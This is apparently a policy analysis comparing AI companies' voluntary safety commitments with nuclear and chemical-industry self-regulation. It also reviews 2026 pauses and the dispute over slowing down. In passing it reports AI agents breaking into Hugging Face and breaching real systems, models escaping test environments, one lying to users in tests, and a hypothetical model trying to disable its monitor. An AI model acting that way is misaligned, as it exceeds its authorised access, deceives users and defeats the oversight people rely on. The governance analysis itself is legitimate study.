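INPO inspects fixed sites that use a few well-known reactor designs, and a plant changes little in two years. An AI company may replace its best model several times in that period, so an inspection every two years would mostly produce grades for models that customers no longer used.

Inspectors could examine a company's habits instead of a particular model. They might ask whether someone reads a monitor's alerts at night, or whether managers have overruled a safety team. The answers may stay true through several generations of models. INPO does something similar when it assesses training, maintenance and how staff correct mistakes.

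The labour required is conceivable. An INPO inspection takes twenty people five or six weeks, or 100 to 120 person-weeks, and Apollo Research's six people at OpenAI will put in about the same over four months. But INPO repeats this effort at every site in the country, and its inspectors look at all aspects of operations, while Apollo's remit is much narrower.

New technology also strains the older schemes. Aalo, which develops small reactors, has doubts about INPO, partly over whether a model built around large reactors suits small ones. The CVE list of software flaws is easier to keep current, because a new flaw only needs another number. AI companies could probably keep a shared list of failures up to date for longer than a shared standard for safeguards.

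### What counts as an accident

Everyone can recognise a plane crash, even if investigators argue about its category, but there is no similar agreement about what counts as an AI accident. If a model tries to disable its monitor during a test and fails, different people may classify the event as an accident, a near miss or a successful test.

Different AI risks resemble the risks of different industries. Small failures of chatbots and agents happen often enough for companies to count, so common categories could help companies learn from them as CAST does. An AI-assisted pandemic is more like the danger that gene synthesis companies face. Companies can't wait for enough cases to analyze, and years without one are only weak evidence of safety.

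Nuclear plants gauge the risk of rare events such as meltdowns by tracking emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation, which occur far more often. AI companies could similarly count the times an agent entered a system outside its task, or measure the share of staged attacks that a filter missed. These figures would be comparable only if every company used the same definitions and looked equally hard for incidents. Otherwise, a company with poor monitoring could report the fewest.

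These measures also need evidence that they predict the larger danger. Engineers know a good deal about how an emergency shutdown could lead to a damaged reactor core, but it is much less clear how a chatbot's jailbreak rate relates to the chance of a biological attack.

### Whether one company's failure harms the rest

After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years and Germany decided to phase out nuclear power. One operator's failure had damaged companies on the other side of the world. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies share a similar risk, because a catastrophe at one could turn the public and governments against them all. It describes the Frontier Model Forum as the beginnings of a collective response but says the Forum has a very long way to go to match the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

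The argument is persuasive for catastrophes but less so for smaller failures. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous advice, its customers can switch to a rival's, so the rival may gain from the scandal. Other companies made new safety promises after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This suggests that the pressure spread beyond OpenAI, but it does not show that those companies lost any business.

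AI companies have tried to organise before a disaster. In 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice. In *Competitor collaboration before a crisis*, Chesbrough contrasts this with the chemical industry, which began its Responsible Care programme only after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. He also found that the Partnership had no process for auditing its members. Nuclear utilities also had no such process before their accident.

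An insurer like NEIL could provide some of the missing pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that governments require frontier developers to buy insurance and encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer they would own together. Each company would then have a direct financial interest in how carefully the others worked. But the paper puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, so the companies would still leave most of the cost of the largest disasters to others.

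## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

Nearly every firm took part in the nuclear and aviation schemes, so researchers cannot compare members with similar non-members. They can in chemical manufacturing, because only some American companies joined the industry's programme, Responsible Care, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required both groups to report their plants' toxic releases since 1987.

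### What Responsible Care asked of its members

The chemical industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster. Its members ratified the programme in October 1989, and the association required all of them to join. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies shared the bad reputation of careless ones.

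Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes specified what companies had to set up but not the results they had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

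Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It was lenient partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another.

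Members had to make their environmental and safety policies public. To test this, campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group called 192 member facilities in 1992 and asked nine questions about those policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58% responded and that 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question.

### Slower progress among members

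King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Members owned about a third of the facilities. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release in a given year, and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

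Large, well-known companies and those that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to join Responsible Care. After joining, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a tenth of the typical variation in a firm's yearly change.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members' average yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped most among non-members, perhaps by drawing public attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss some of the benefit. But Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so the programme may not have caused the change.

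Members might have improved more slowly because membership protected them. King and Lenox describe the programme as a possible "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike. After an accident, a company with a poor record could point to its membership, and campaigners would have more trouble singling it out. But their models explained less than 7% of the variation in yearly progress, partly because a plant's pollution may hardly change for years and then drop when the plant installs new equipment.

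### When dirtier firms join first

The effect of a voluntary programme is hard to measure because members and non-members may differ before it begins. For example, if the two dirtiest of an industry's four plants joined a programme that had no effect, members would still pollute more than non-members.

| | Releases before | Releases five years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each plant that joined | 100 tonnes | 80 tonnes | −20% |
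| Each plant that stayed out | 40 tonnes | 36 tonnes | −10% |

After five years, members release more than twice as much as non-members and have cut their releases twice as fast, but the programme caused neither difference. The plants that joined were dirtier to begin with and had more cheap improvements left to make. Someone could therefore wrongly conclude that the programme does harm by comparing release levels, or that it works by comparing reductions.

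The error could also go the other way. If the two plants were dirty because their technology was hard to clean up, they might have cut their releases by only 5%, and the useless programme would appear to slow progress. A researcher can't know in advance which error to expect.

One remedy, called matching, is to compare each member with a non-member that started out similar. If a fifth plant released 100 tonnes at the start, did not join and also cut its releases to 80, the apparent benefit disappears. Matching fails if the plants differ in some way that the data do not record, for example if the members' managers had already ordered new equipment.

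Another remedy, called fixed effects, compares each firm with itself before and after it joins. This removes any difference between firms that stays the same over time. When King and Lenox tried it, they found no clear difference between members and non-members. But few firms joined or left during the period, so the estimate was imprecise and could have missed a real effect.

Researchers also have to account for pollution reductions that would have happened anyway. The EPA launched its own voluntary programme, 33/50, in 1991. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, note that one study credited the programme with significant reductions, while a later study argued that the effect vanished after accounting for changes over time.

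### A stronger test of the pollution record

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the selection problem with instrumental variables. An instrument is something that makes a plant more likely to join but has no other effect on its pollution. They could look for one because whole companies join Responsible Care, while each plant has its own pollution level.

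Suppose regulators put pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey. Joining the voluntary programme now costs the company less because it has to clean up that plant anyway. When it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey has no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana, so researchers can compare the Louisiana plant with a similar one whose owner faced no such pressure elsewhere.

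This simplified example uses invented numbers. Of 100 plants whose sister plants are under pressure, 60 belong to the programme, and all 100 release an average of 104 tonnes each. Of 100 plants without such sister plants, 20 belong, and all 100 release an average of 100 tonnes each. The pressure is linked to 40 more members and 400 more tonnes, so the estimated effect of membership is 400 divided by 40, or 10 extra tonnes per member plant.

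Gamper-Rabindran and Finger applied a more elaborate version to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent non-member plant. Pollution across all the plants fell by an average of about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of that decline.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee. Membership was associated with an increase of roughly 20% before correcting for selection and 3 to 5% after. The corrected increase was too small to distinguish from zero, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The published estimate for pollution relative to plant size is 15.1%, outside that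 range. The sample changed between versions, but such a large shift suggests the estimate depends heavily on the data and method.

The instruments also depend on the assumption that pressure in New Jersey affects Louisiana's pollution only through membership, which no test can fully confirm. The assumption fails if the company in the example learns a cleaner process in New Jersey and uses it in Louisiana. Still, neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, nor did King and Lenox.

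### Fewer accidents under the same programme

The same two researchers reached a very different conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

Details in their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, make the size of this effect doubtful. The study counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Member plants had more of these accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The benefit appears only because the model estimates that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. That is a large difference to assume, even though members'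 plants were larger and more hazardous and so may well have started with a higher rate.

The estimate was also statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used matching instead of an instrumental variable, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. They estimated that even this smaller benefit saved $180 million a year.

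Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with pollution to the cost of each improvement. An accident can destroy a plant and raise its insurance and legal bills, and workers also want a safer workplace. A company may be able to prevent some accidents just by getting its senior managers to pay attention, and Responsible Care gave them a reason to by making chief executives sign reports and answer to their peers. Reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and cutting releases that the law allows may bring a company no profit.

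This fits the theory of costly safeguards, but the benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme helped only its early members or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### Adding outside auditors

In 1996, the association introduced reviews by people from other member companies, but these were not audits and did not identify breaches of the law. When the Public Interest Research Group repeated its telephone test in 1998, only 25% of the facilities were willing and able to give the information the programme required.

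In 2002 the association approved certification of members' management practices by independent auditors. Certification became mandatory in 2005, and every member had to complete its first round by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. The industry responded to Lenox's findings by pointing to a modernised management system and outside verification of a new security programme, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

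The change let researchers test the effect of audits within a single programme. They could measure how much members improved after certification began and subtract non-members' improvement over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. If members' releases fell by 12% and non-members' by 10%, certification would account for only 2 percentage points of the members' reduction, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

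Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. Both papers corrected for companies' choice to join.

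These tests could still have missed a modest benefit, especially for accidents, which are infrequent. The timing may also have hidden a benefit. By 2002, according to Li and colleagues, government regulation had caught up with much of what Responsible Care required, so auditors may have been checking for practices the law already required.

Andrew King gives a more favourable account in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. He cites a federal report that found his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The research may well have encouraged the association to hire auditors, but the later studies do not show that the auditors made plants cleaner or safer.

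### The ISO 14001 comparison

Studies of ISO 14001, another audited programme, are more encouraging. ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a facility's effects on the environment. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it covers an organisation's procedures, which an outside auditor checks before the facility receives a certificate.

*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared facilities with and without ISO 14001 certification among more than 3,000 that American law classed as major sources of air pollution. The certified facilities reduced their emissions more. Potoski and Prakash call ISO 14001 a "weak sword" because its monitoring and penalties are weak. The result therefore suggests that a programme can improve behaviour without harsh punishment, and it supports their theory of voluntary programmes as clubs.

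In a separate study of nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified facilities complied with the Clean Air Act better than they would have without certification. Both studies accounted for each facility's past record and tried to correct for the fact that facilities chose whether to seek certification.

*Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* lists three studies with less optimistic findings, one of them by King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak. It also notes that the vast majority of facilities that adopt all or part of an environmental management system never have an outsider certify it. A company that says it "follows" a management standard may therefore mean something much weaker than certification.

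### What audits and sanctions add

The main results disagree about audits.

| Study | Programme and outcome | Facilities and years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Responsible Care without audits; pollution | 3,606; 1987–1996 | Members improved more slowly, or no clear difference |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Responsible Care without audits; pollution | 3,278; 1988–2001 | 15.9% higher |
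| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Responsible Care without audits; accidents | 2,963; 1988–2001 | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year |
| Vidovic and colleagues | Audits added to Responsible Care; pollution | 821; 1996–2010 | No discernible effect |
| Li and colleagues | Audits added to Responsible Care; accidents | 1,136; 1996–2010 | No significant effect |
| Potoski and Prakash | ISO 14001 with audits; pollution | More than 3,000 | Certified facilities cut more |

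How firms came to be audited is a likelier explanation for the disagreement than the kind of audit. Responsible Care members could choose a certificate that combined the programme's requirements with ISO 14001, so some of them passed much the same inspection. Companies sought ISO 14001 certificates voluntarily, and those that expected to pass had more reason to apply. Responsible Care required every member to hire an auditor, including any that would have preferred not to. Some of the apparent benefit of ISO 14001 may therefore come from differences between facilities that the studies could not fully control for.

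The studies also make slightly different comparisons. Potoski and Prakash compare having a certificate with having none, while the later Responsible Care studies measure the effect of adding an audit to a programme that companies had already followed for 15 years.

Sanctions are harder to study because trade associations have rarely used them. King and Lenox concluded that programmes may need explicit penalties from "informed outsiders", but their data contained no programme with such penalties, so they could not measure their effect. The suggestion is a reasonable inference from two cases, based partly on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which was backed by a government regulator.

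Audits and expulsion should also solve different problems. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, draws on his studies with King and with Jennifer Nash to discuss adverse selection, in which poor performers join to improve their image, and moral hazard, in which members stop trying once they have joined. An audit can expose a member that has stopped trying, and the threat of expulsion can also discourage poor performers from joining. If the association in the four-plant example expelled any plant that released more than 60 tonnes, the two dirty plants would have to cut their releases or stay out, and membership would become some evidence of lower releases.

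An expulsion rule would also make the programme look more effective than it is. A simple comparison would find members cleaner than non-members even if the rule had only kept dirty plants out, without reducing anyone's pollution. Researchers would need to separate the firms that improved to join from those that were already clean.

Some kinds of industry may also be more likely to adopt voluntary programmes. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries where citizens and government think that firms lack self-control or that their work is inherently unsafe. Results from these industries may not apply to one that the public trusts more.

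### Pollution and rare disasters

King and Lenox measured pollution because accidents are rare and reveal little about a single firm's performance. But the industry had created Responsible Care largely in response to one accident that killed thousands. From the pollution data alone, the programme would appear to have failed, but accident data from the same years suggest that it may have saved lives. The results can differ because a company can take great care to avoid an explosion while neglecting steady, legal releases.

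Ordinary accidents are an imperfect guide to disasters. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 304 accidents over 23,780 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant operating for one year), and none was remotely on the scale of Bhopal. When they looked only at fatal accidents, they found no statistically significant effect.

No realistic sample could directly measure the effect on disasters of that size. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such a disaster each year, and a programme halves it. The study had 7,929 plant-years from members, so the expected number of disasters would fall from about 0.08 to 0.04, and researchers would almost certainly see none either way. To see about 20 disasters instead of 40, they would need about 4 million plant-years, roughly 500 times as many as they had.

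AI researchers have even less data. King and Lenox could study 1,500 firms because American law required detailed public reports, and they warned that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. There are only about a dozen frontier AI developers, and they do not report harms to a common inventory. Counts of frequent failures, such as successful jailbreaks, may not be an adequate substitute, because the chemical studies suggest that a programme could improve these counts without making a catastrophe less likely, or reduce the risk of a catastrophe without changing the counts.

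## How AI firms' shared commitments have fared under competition

AI companies keep no shared record of the harms their models cause, so researchers checking whether the companies honour their promises mostly score what the companies publish. The scores differ widely between firms, but they show less about what happens to a promise when a rival pulls ahead. The changes OpenAI and Anthropic made to their own policies, and the models they held back in 2026, show this more clearly.

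### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies: the seven original signatories and nine that signed later. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

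OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, with 4 points, or 13%. The average was 53%.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. Many earned full marks by default because they made no audio or image models, but the eight that did still averaged about 84%. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that writes a technical standard for such labels, and all six scored 100%. The other two, Apple and Stability AI, did not. The shared standard appears to have succeeded, but taking part in the group itself helped companies score well, because one of the four indicators was working with industry peers on this kind of standard.

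Companies scored worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which does not match its scores for individual companies.) They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

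The low score for weight security is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues used only what companies had released about themselves by 31 December 2024, excluding press reports and leaks. A zero could mean that a company had poor security, or that it had good security and kept the details private, which is a sensible precaution against theft. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not on how they guarded the weights.

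The method could also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the same company did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with about 40% for the other ten companies. As with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, the firms that joined may have differed from the others before they joined. The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early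 signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether signing changed the companies' behaviour.

### Scoring frameworks and wider practice

Stelling and colleagues scored AI companies' published frameworks, relying entirely on those public documents. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices, so low scores for a young industry are not surprising.

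A company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve had already published on each criterion would score 54%. Companies had copied the general idea of a framework from one another much more readily than the strictest parts. The gap between the combined best practice and the median company was widest for governance, such as who can overrule whom, where the scores were 75% and 20%.

Stelling and colleagues also found wording that would let companies yield to competitive pressure. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and several measured their risk relative to what competitors had already released. Some had weakened commitments between versions without a clear explanation, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company learned something new about the risk or found the old promise too burdensome.

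The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
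| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The index draws on the companies' own statements, outside tests of their models and investigative journalism. It relies mainly on public information, and the institute had to assume that official reports were truthful. The institute also sent a survey to each of the nine companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied.

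Some of the index's indicators reward openness or agreement with a policy more than safe practice. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Mistral, which publishes models for anyone to download, told AFP that the index's framework did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That objection is fair for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

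The Future of Life Institute's index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as they approached their red lines, some citing what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policy documents show two ways this happened.

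### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full framework allows OpenAI to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in the area concerned, once it has rigorously confirmed that such a release has happened. It must also:

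- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledge the change;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason was that a rival's unprotected model would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of attempts to get help with a pathogen, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 40%. An attacker who knows this will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter filters will mostly hinder legitimate biologists. But some attackers won't know which model is easier to misuse, and if OpenAI loosened its filters, the others could switch to its model when the rival closed their accounts. OpenAI could therefore have trouble showing that looser filters would add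 no meaningful risk.

OpenAI included the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". If only two companies had such a clause, it would work fairly well, because neither could drop below the other. But if a third company's filters stopped only 10% of attempts, the other two could loosen theirs a long way and still be more protective. The clause therefore ties the minimum level of protection to the least careful company with a dangerous model.

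OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders would at least know about it. But OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI having to acknowledge an adjustment.

The same revision also narrowed the framework in a way that had less to do with rivals. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, noted that it removed mass manipulation and disinformation. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that it would handle the problem through rules on how people use its products.

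### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy included a commitment to pause and safeguards meant to keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy, which "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outruns its ability to follow its safety procedures.

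Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) first gives recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out a roadmap for Anthropic's own work and describes the reports it will publish on its models' risks. An appendix covers "Commitments Related to Competitors", and Anthropic kept it in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

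Competition was central to the case for the change. As PC Gamer summed up Anthropic's reasoning, there was no point in pausing while everybody else was "blazing ahead". An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, defended the move away from "hard commitments" in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee noted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones, but conceded that people could easily have thought otherwise and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

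A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees told him that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. His recollection could be accurate even if the policy contained an escape clause, since employees may not have mentioned the clause when they described the policy. The misunderstanding matters for cooperation because a rival that thought Anthropic would stop whatever happened had a different reason to be careful from one that had read the escape clause.

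Anthropic also judged that the old policy had achieved only some of its aims. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company credited the policy with improving its own safeguards and influencing its rivals' frameworks. But the policy had not produced agreement on how risky particular models were, especially in biology, and governments had acted slowly. thezvi objects that Anthropic once had a barrier to release and now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable.

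The change largely follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses from pausing, while the public still faces the danger from its rivals' models. This is a reasonable argument against promising an unconditional pause, but a weaker one for dropping a pause when the company's own model is the most dangerous one available, because no rival has yet created the same risk.

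OpenAI named a specific event that would let it loosen its safeguards, and tied the decision to a public announcement. Anthropic removed its promise without waiting for any particular release by a rival. OpenAI's change is easier for outsiders to check because it depends on an identifiable event.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

Companies sometimes still showed restraint as they retreated from their promises. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos to only a handful of trusted organisations because of the model's ability to find security flaws, as NDTV reports. Anthropic's own policy did not require it to limit the release.

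By early July, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that they attached many conditions. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to pause first, and nobody had defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

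OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during tests. Over the next five months, the two companies announced several unilateral delays.

| Announced | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment; its largest planned run; much of its Astra and cyber research | Tighter standards for more capable models |
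| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not meet its safety standards |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The general release of new advanced models; early training of its next model, by six weeks | Time for changes to staffing and technology |

In August, OpenAI said that its measures were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had first paused some work earlier that month, after finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its 2025 framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, so the pause was roughly what OpenAI had promised. This may be the best example so far of a published threshold slowing a company down. However, the finding came within weeks of OpenAI's most embarrassing security failure, so it is unclear whether the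 threshold would have had the same effect otherwise.

OpenAI was less prepared than it had intended to be. In 2025, it expected to update its safety framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, it was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to trace to the framework. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of events in September, reports that the model was adept at lying to users in tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", because the company had to balance persistence at a task against unauthorised behaviour. The framework tracks biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, but not lying to users. OpenAI also gave up less than if it had withheld an entirely new generation, because it could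 still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier that month.

Anthropic's delay came last and looks the most expensive. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company moved the start of early training from November to January and is using the time to transfer technical employees to safety work and set up computers that better protect its model weights. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that the new wave of transfers involves more than 100 people and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress.

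Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. The wait is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. It gives people some time to test a model, but it would not help if the tests missed a problem.

Anthropic slowed its own work, but it also broke with a shared practice that autumn. Fladgate reports that the company decided not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, although most large developers, including Anthropic, had usually offered such access over the previous two years.

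### The dispute over slowing down

In mid-September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He cited the attack on Hugging Face, the risk of serious harm from swarms of misaligned agents, and early signs of recursive self-improvement. He proposed permanent access for outside evaluators, common safety standards among the leading developers, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. He also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so the developers could work together.

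Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call. Altman told a conference that it was great for the industry to say "we want to come together", according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Musk suggested that companies test each other's models before release.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed that companies needed to coordinate, arguing, in Fladgate's summary, that they already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra gives his view some support, since the company gave up a release without any agreement to do so. But by then Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all confirmed that models had escaped from their test environments, so the incentives had not been strong enough to prevent that.

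Two days after Amodei's essay, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected to the warnings themselves. He called the "confluence of these words" and the prediction "alarming and troubling", and said, "It's irresponsible." eNCA took him to be suggesting a coordinated campaign. He later told the New York Times that warnings of human extinction were unscientific and that he opposed new AI regulations. But he also said that a laboratory unable to contain its experiments should shut down rather than ship an unsafe product, which went further than Amodei's request that companies slow down.

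Huang and Zuckerberg have commercial reasons for their views, as do the people they disagree with. Nvidia sells the chips that power most AI systems, and a slower industry might buy fewer of them. The leading laboratories might benefit from writing rules that smaller rivals had to follow, which is the basis of Aidan Gomez's charge that the laboratories are forming a cartel. These interests are a reason to look for evidence beyond the executives' statements, but they do not show who is right.

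An endorsement also requires very little of the person who gives it. Musk backed the call two months after xAI received an F in the safety index, whose reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. Senator Bernie Sanders said people could not trust technology executives to keep such pledges, and demanded binding international rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a legally binding agreement to probe each other's commercial models for weaknesses, according to Fladgate. It may prove firmer than the endorsements. Each company would give the other access through its ordinary API and guarantee not to keep the other's data. The agreement would repeat their 2025 exercise, this time under contract. The companies evidently see value in being able to enforce their promises in court, which would take the arrangement beyond a soft norm.

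### Norms, fear and self-interest

The companies may have held back because they had come to agree on what responsible conduct was, because the July incidents frightened them, or because restraint was good for business. More than one of these motives could apply, but they lead to different expectations about what happens next.

The case for shared norms rests mainly on events before July. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April although no written rule required it, and three leading developers had already accepted the idea of a pause in principle. Their acceptance is weak evidence, however, because they attached conditions that nobody had met, so a company that never intended to pause could have made the same statement as one that sincerely wanted to. Written support for the norm also seems to have been declining, since four large developers had weakened their promises to pause by June.

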